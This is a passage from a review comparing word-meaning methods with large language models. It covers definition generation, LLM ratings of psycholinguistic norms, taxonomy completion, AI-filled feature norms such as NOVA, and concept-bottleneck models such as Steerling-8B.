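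In an earlier project, people rated how similar the word's meaning was in pairs of these sentences, and a program used the ratings to group the sentences into clusters. The clusters roughly correspond to senses but have no names, so Giulianelli and colleagues labelled each one with its most typical definition. Five judges saw the labels for 136 clusters, each beside five example sentences, and found 80 per cent of the labels good enough. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

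The labels can show how a word's meaning has changed. In the earlier period, "record" had one sense, a document about past events. The later period added two more, a gramophone recording and a best score. Only the recording's definition was close to the old one, which suggests that this sense grew out of the document sense. For "ball", the labels revealed a clustering mistake that had grouped golf balls and ballpoint pens with bullets. Giulianelli and colleagues chose these examples by hand. The judges compared labels with sentences, so their approval shows that a label fits how people use the word, but not that it describes anything inside the model.

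*Explaining novel senses using definition generation with open language models* (2025) extends the method to new senses of Finnish, Russian and German words. A recurring problem is that a generator words the same sense in several ways, which creates senses that don't exist. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) reduces this by training the generator further on pairs of better and worse outputs. The extra training also made generators better at detecting changes of meaning, unless they were already strong. *SemBench* (2026) returns to Noraset and colleagues' original idea, but uses the quality of definitions to measure how well language models capture meaning instead of what word vectors contain. The objection about stock phrases applies to this measure too.

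Vectors remain useful for detecting changes in word meaning. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) reports tests from 2025 in which BERT-like models detected changes better than ChatGPT did, especially small changes over short periods. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* pairs its definition generator with a separate model, XL-Durel, to give an expert on sustainable finance a list of terms and explain how their senses shifted over time.

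## How the methods compare with large language models

The claim that language models have overtaken the older methods can mean several things. A model can now answer questions directly, such as whether a raven is a bird or how dangerous people think tigers are, without word vectors or a thesaurus. It can also fill in the feature tables that give vectors their named dimensions, or have internal units that correspond to named concepts. Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others, since a model could rate words exactly as people do while its internal units remained impossible to interpret.

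### Asking a model to rate words

In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models the questions that psychologists had asked people. In the Glasgow norms, people rated 5,553 words for qualities such as how exciting, pleasant, concrete or familiar they are. In the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience 39,707 words through touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body. The prompts used the same wording and added a request to answer only with a number.

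A language model assigns a probability to every number it might give, so the researchers used the average:

rating = Σ n × P(n)

If a model gives a probability of 0.1 to the answer 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, its rating is the weighted average, 4.2. These averages generally agreed with people's ratings better than the most likely answer did.

The models agreed with people more closely on the Glasgow norms than on the Lancaster ones, and GPT-4o did best on both. People rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42. GPT-4o gave them 7 and 2.96, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B rated them almost the same, at 4.73 and 4.50. Conde and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the sensory ratings because they have no bodies and learn mostly from text.

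The wording of the prompt may also explain some of the low scores. Taste was among the features that Chersoni and colleagues predicted best from vectors learned only from text. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01, although text about lemons must often mention their taste. The prompt asked "to what extent do you experience" the word by tasting, and zero is arguably the right answer for a computer program. Asking how strongly people experience the word would show whether the wording lowered the scores.

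Few words have much to do with taste or smell, so most ratings are close to zero, and a rank correlation depends heavily on the order of words that barely relate to either sense. The ordinary Pearson correlation gives more weight to words like "lemon", and it was considerably higher for both senses. Models that can process images did no better on vision than models that can't, which is some evidence that pictures alone would not close the gap.

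These models date from 2024. Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) report in *To Words and Beyond* that simple prompting now gives ratings of pleasantness, excitement and concreteness that correlate with people's. But models need fine-tuning (further training on human data) to estimate the age at which people learn a word or how quickly they recognise it. They also found that fine-tuned models could predict how memorable a sentence is and how long people take to read it, while prompting gave very mixed results. One likely reason is that people often write about whether something is pleasant but hardly ever about how long they took to read it.

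Fine-tuning can help with ratings too. In *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to collecting such data, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation between the model's familiarity ratings and people's from 0.8 to 0.9. A fair comparison would be with a vector method trained on the same ratings, such as Erk and Apidianaki's adjusted scales, since an unadjusted scale between opposites uses no ratings.

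A high correlation doesn't mean that the ratings are the same. A model that rates every word exactly one point too high still has a Pearson correlation of 1. *Machine individuality* (2026) gives models 14 sets of word norms to separate such differences in how models use the scale from differences in how they judge particular words.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also tests models' word ratings against brain recordings. Five models, up to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words on ten dimensions, following the instructions given to human raters. The researchers then used both sets of ratings to predict people's brain activity. This test is harder to pass by memorising, because a model's training text may include published ratings but is unlikely to include the brain recordings.

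### Naming the more general term

Taxonomies offer a different test, in which the model must supply a word's hypernym. In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 44,772 examples from WordNet. Each example contained a word, its definition and its hypernym. For "tiger", defined as a large feline of Asian forests, the hypernym was "big cat".

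They also trained a second version on 36,775 examples, leaving out every word that appeared in their tests. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, multiplied by 100. A correct answer counts as 1 in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on.

| | General English | Medicine | Music | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 45.2 | 64.5 | 77.2 | 25.1 | 37.6 |
| TaxoLLaMA, trained on WordNet only | 38.1 | 43.1 | 42.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
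| TaxoLLaMA, also trained on the task's own examples | 54.4 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 51.6 | 57.4 |
| The same, without the test words in its WordNet training | 51.6 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 51.0 | 58.6 |

Leaving out the test words lowered scores by two to four points in English, so memorised WordNet entries explain only a small part of the success. The drop is a minimum estimate of the effect of memorisation, because LLaMA-2 may have been trained on WordNet before fine-tuning. Training on the task's own examples made a much larger difference.

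The definitions also helped, and word vectors don't come with them. Most definitions begin with a general class, so the prompt often nearly contains the answer, as "large feline" does for "big cat". Where a test set had no definitions, Moskvoretskii and colleagues took them from Wikidata or had ChatGPT write them.

The model was much weaker at correctly placing new terms in specialised taxonomies. Even after fine-tuning, it scored 24.9 in computer science and 29.8 in psychology, while an earlier method, TaxoEnrich, scored 57.8 and 58.3. TaxoEnrich uses information about the terms above and below each position in the tree, whereas the model is given only a word and its definition.

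TaxoLLaMA finds which of two words is more general by comparing how unexpected each is as the hypernym of the other. "Animal" should be a much less surprising hypernym for "dog" than "dog" is for "animal". LEAR represents this difference in generality as a difference in vector length, which a person can look up. TaxoLLaMA has to run twice for every pair, and it produces two probabilities that nobody can trace to a WordNet entry.

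### Letting a model complete the feature table

Feature norms omit much that people know, and better vectors can't close that gap. Most people list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans. When asked, most also agree that it is true of a beer bottle and a cello. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, used language models to ask that question for every empty cell. They call the result NOVA, for Norms Optimized Via AI:

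1. Fifty people listed features for 786 concrete nouns, which gave about 25,000 phrases.
2. A program merged phrases that differed only in wording, such as "is furry" and "feels furry". About 20,000 remained, and the researchers kept a random 8,200 of them.
3. Another 556 people judged whether features were true of words, for a sample of 10,545 pairs with at least five judgements each.
4. The researchers tested several models on the 6,122 pairs where everyone had agreed.
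5. Flan-T5 XXL, which runs on a researcher's own hardware, then judged all 6.4 million empty cells. It answered "true" for 534,010 of them, and GPT-4o rechecked those answers.

The average number of features per word rose from about 20 in the human table to about 700 in NOVA, while the share of features that belonged to only one word fell from 78 per cent to 5 per cent.

Suresh and colleagues tested whether the extra features were useful by asking 31 students 1,424 questions about which of two things is more similar to a third. The human table put "accordion" closer to "geyser" than to "flute", while NOVA put it closer to "flute". The students' majority choice matched NOVA 86.2 per cent of the time and fastText word vectors 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

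The comparison with the human table is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose only questions on which the two tables disagreed, so a score of 86.2 for NOVA means 13.8 for the human table. On ordinary questions the two would often agree. The random selection in step 2 had also removed more than half of the human table's features. With about 20 features per word, most of them unique, "accordion" and "flute" may have shared none, making the table's answer close to arbitrary.

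Good similarities don't guarantee that the individual entries are right either. Suresh and colleagues measured the models' accuracy with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(share of true features accepted) − z(share of false features accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The best combination of models had a d′ above 3, which is high. But most of the 6.4 million cells are false, so even a low error rate produces many errors. With a d′ of 3, models that accepted 83 per cent of the true features would also accept 2 per cent of the false ones. About 119,000 of the 534,010 new entries, more than a fifth, would then be wrong.

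The true rate could be lower or higher than in this example, because the d′ comes only from pairs on which people agreed, and they disagreed on about 40 per cent of the sample. It is also unclear how many answers GPT-4o rejected. Adding all 534,010 to the human entries gives 699 features per word, almost exactly the reported average, so either GPT-4o rejected hardly any or 534,010 is the number left after the recheck. A few wrong entries among 700 barely change a cosine, but they would mislead someone who looked up one of those cells.

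### Vectors made of answers

Each row of NOVA is in effect a vector of answers to 8,200 yes-or-no questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* describes this approach in general terms.

The questions "Is it black?", "Can it fly?" and "Is it a musical instrument?" give a raven and a crow the same vector, (1, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1. A cello that is not black gets (0, 0, 1). A researcher can separate the two birds by adding the question "Is it usually more than 55 centimetres long?" The other dimensions keep their meanings, and nothing needs retraining. Adding a category to GloVe's training objective would mean retraining from scratch.

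A question is also more exact than a heading such as TASTE, which covers refinement and, unintentionally, Polish towns. However, the question gives only the dimension's intended meaning. A model might answer "Is it dangerous?" partly based on how often a word appears in news about accidents. People can check for this by answering the same question for a sample of words, as in step 3 of NOVA.

Such vectors also have weaknesses. A yes-or-no answer can't express how large a raven is, and "crane" needs two rows unless the question specifies the bird or the machine. Many of NOVA's nouns come from a list of words chosen to be unambiguous, so its results don't show how well the method handles ambiguous ones. Each new question also has to be asked about every word, which takes 786 calls for NOVA and would take about 1.3 million for the vocabulary of the 2025 GloVe vectors.

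### Named concepts inside a language model

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts among its internal units. An ordinary language model ends with a vector h, and calculates a score for each possible output token from the dot product of h with that token's own vector. Madsen and colleagues inserted a layer that splits h into labelled and unlabelled parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

- Kᵢ is the direction that stands for named concept i, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active it is.
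- Uⱼ and uⱼ are the same for 101,196 concepts without names, which the model learns by itself.
- ε is whatever the concepts fail to capture.

If W is the vector of an output token such as "wings", the concept "birds" adds exactly kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) to the token's score. The explanation is part of the calculation, whereas in property inference a separate model predicts features from a finished vector. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position, far fewer than 33,732 but still well above the ten or so features that people can probably keep in mind.

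The names come from labels on passages of text, and a label doesn't show which words in the passage express the concept. The model learns by predicting hidden tokens, so the training combines the concept's activations at those positions:

k(passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) …

With activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.64. But 100 hidden tokens with an activation of 0.01 each give 0.63. A faint activation on every token therefore fits the label almost as well as a clear activation on the right token. A later stage of training used about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens.

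Madsen and colleagues report that, before the model's final training to follow instructions, the concepts account for 87.6 per cent of its output scores by absolute size. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the two aren't reported separately. If the named concepts added 1.3 to a word's score, the unnamed ones 0.9 and the remainder 0.3, the reported share would be 2.2/2.5, or 88 per cent, but only 52 per cent would come from concepts with a name that a person could read.

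### What the 100-concept study tested

A language model wrote the concepts' names, so Madsen and colleagues checked whether people would recognise them. They picked 100 concepts from across the library and, for each one, listed the words most overrepresented in passages with that label. Nine people saw only these words, proposed a name and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. The average rating was 3.52, with 55 per cent of ratings at 4 or 5 and 17 per cent at 1 or 2.

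Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. This part covered only 34 of the concepts:

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in the taxonomy | 2.08 |

People preferred the model's names to those written by other participants, which is good evidence that the names are meaningful and not merely fluent. But the model had an advantage because it based each name on 50 to 100 short descriptions of passages, while the participants had only the word list and often no expertise in the subject.

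The study tested whether the names fit the labelled text, but it didn't test the units inside Steerling. To test those, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and had a language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Mistral-Small-3.1 had also written the passage descriptions and the concept names. Earlier work suggests that a strong language model can stand in for human judges on some tasks like this, but an independent judge would have been more convincing here.

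Changing the concepts provides stronger evidence. The researchers pushed the model towards one of 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. In the version before the later training, the concept's presence rose from 0.03 to 1.07, so its direction influenced the output roughly as its name suggests. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however hard the researchers pushed. Mentioning the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for presence and produced much better prose, rated 1.59 against 0.97 for pushing. Later training raised the scores for pushing to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for prose.

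A concept can pass this test even if its name is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a unit called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The unit's effect on each output score would be known exactly, but a reader who relied on its name would miss the information about gender. The full gender vectors of Hurtado Bodell and colleagues had the reverse problem, because some of the information about gender was outside the dimension named for it.

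### A list of concepts with a taxonomy on top

Madsen and colleagues sorted their concepts into the Library of Congress book classification, where they occupy about 2,600 of the 6,517 positions. Science accounts for 38 per cent of them, technology and social sciences for 15 per cent each, and medicine for 8 per cent. These proportions reflect the text the concepts came from rather than an editor's view of what matters.

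The classification helped to organise the concepts and choose a varied sample for the human study. The training objective does not use it and has no term for one concept being more general than another, so a passage about ravens could activate a narrow concept without activating the broader one above it. Steerling therefore has a built-in vocabulary of concepts without a hierarchy like WordNet's.

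It is hard to isolate how much building in concepts lowers a model's scores, because the models compared with Steerling used more computing power and different training data. Before instruction training, Steerling averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, and six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 per cent on six different benchmarks, while the three strongest comparison models scored between 51.7 and 55.4.

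### Looking for concepts after training

Sparse autoencoders start from a trained language model instead, and a second model usually names the dimensions they produce. Madsen and colleagues object that these dimensions describe the model from outside, so the model may not use them to produce its output. They also cite a 2026 study in which autoencoders with different random starting points found different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some tests. Paulo and Belrose replaced features with values predicted from the features' explanations and got mostly negative results, which is consistent with the objection.

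Some of the features the autoencoders find recur across models. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared features from the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity was most similar. In the middle layers, the matched features had an average correlation of about 0.6.

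They then compared the matched sets as wholes. One measure, based on how strongly combinations of features in one model vary with combinations in the other, reached 0.73, against less than 0.04 for random matches. As with QVEC-CCA, rotation doesn't affect this measure, so it can't show that individual features mean the same thing in both models. A measure based on the distances between features reached only 0.22. The two models seem to share much of their information but arrange it differently.

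Son and colleagues also compared groups of words for concepts such as emotions. They started with lists from GPT-4o and used WordNet only to add more specific words. The features for "happy" and "sad" could match across the two models even if neither model represented happiness as a kind of emotion. Testing for the hierarchy would require checking whether the relation between a word and its category, such as "raven" and "bird", has a consistent form across thousands of WordNet links, including links not used to find that form.

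### What a fair comparison needs

Competing methods should be tested on the same words. Conde and colleagues tested the Glasgow qualities on 5,553 words and the sensory ones on 39,707, so the lower sensory scores may partly reflect a harder or rarer vocabulary. *Where meaning lives* (2026) looks for human-rated features in the layers of language models. The number of rated words in its source ranges from 703 to 79,671 per feature, so the researchers chose 9,966 words to make 58 features overlap as much as possible.

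Comparisons should also specify whether they test a model's answers or its vectors. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) tests both, using 2,555 questions about which of two terms is closer to a third. One test compares the vectors at each layer, and the other puts the questions to the model in words. A model could answer correctly even if a plain cosine between its vectors gave the wrong result, just as a person can associate "day" with "night" and still know that they are opposites.

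A language model's score sometimes depends partly on a hand-built resource. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives the models pairs of descriptions and words from WordNet as examples before taking their vectors for SimLex-999. Comparing those vectors with plain GloVe would partly measure the value of the descriptions. Retrofitted vectors would be a fairer comparison because they also use a hand-built resource.

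Published norms may also be in a model's training data. Conde and colleagues warn in their norming guide that nobody can rule this out for closed models, or for downloadable models whose training text is secret. One remedy is to collect new human judgements, as Suresh and colleagues did from students. Another is to use a model with public training data, although Conde and colleagues found that such models performed less well.

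Word vectors also give more repeatable results than language models. The cosine between two words in a file of GloVe vectors is the same every time. A language model can be set to choose its most likely answer, but commercial models still vary slightly, and their owners can change them without notice. Earlier questions in the same conversation can also affect the ratings. The guide suggests rating the words in two different orders and treating a correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings as a sign that the answers probably depend on the order.

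A published table like NOVA removes much of this problem because its answers don't change. It also costs far less than asking people. Suresh and colleagues paid $1.40 for about 110 judgements. At that rate, five judgements on each of the 6.4 million empty cells would have cost about $410,000. The models' answers need checking against people's, but a sample is enough to estimate the error rate.

### Correct answers and inspectable reasons

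Even when a model's rating is correct, its explanation of the rating isn't reliable. The norming guide advises against simply asking for one, because the model may list the textbook factors behind familiarity regardless of what its network computed. Generated definitions can also be fluent without describing the vector they came from.

With NASARI, by contrast, a person can trace a similarity score back to its parts. This makes mistakes, such as its high score for "day" and "night", easier to find but doesn't prevent them. When only the rating matters, as in choosing words for a psychology experiment, a well-tested language model may be the better tool. When someone has to dispute or correct the result, a score they can trace can be more useful, even if it is wrong and the language model's is right.

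### The case for fixed dimensions, and the case against

The main argument for fixed dimensions is that they mean the same thing from one study to the next. Madsen and colleagues note that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same output. With an agreed list of concepts, at least the terms of the explanation stay the same. A historian who tracks the word "record" across two centuries also needs fixed terms, because a model that words its definitions differently each time can make an unchanged sense look new.

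People can also question a curated resource's choices with its editors. An editor can explain why Roget's puts "raven" under "Blackness", and a critic can propose moving it. The names in Steerling's library came from a program that grouped 14 million tags. Steerling's developers tested a sample of the names rather than reviewing each one, and they acknowledge that some domains may need a separate audit.

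One drawback of hand-built lists is that they reflect what their makers thought to include. NOVA shows how much people leave out even when describing familiar objects. Single words also describe whole passages poorly, which is why Madsen and colleagues rejected an existing dictionary of 40,000 word-based concepts. For example, the idea of ranked-choice ballot counting doesn't fit easily into one thesaurus entry.

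Language models weaken the objection that hand-built tables cover too little, since they can fill in missing values and suggest new dimensions. People can still choose the questions, keep a dated version of the table and check a sample of the answers. But adding concepts may never be enough to cover everything a model uses. Steerling has about 135,000 concepts, three quarters of them unnamed. When its designers tried removing the remainder ε, so that every prediction had to pass through those concepts, performance fell so much that they put it back.
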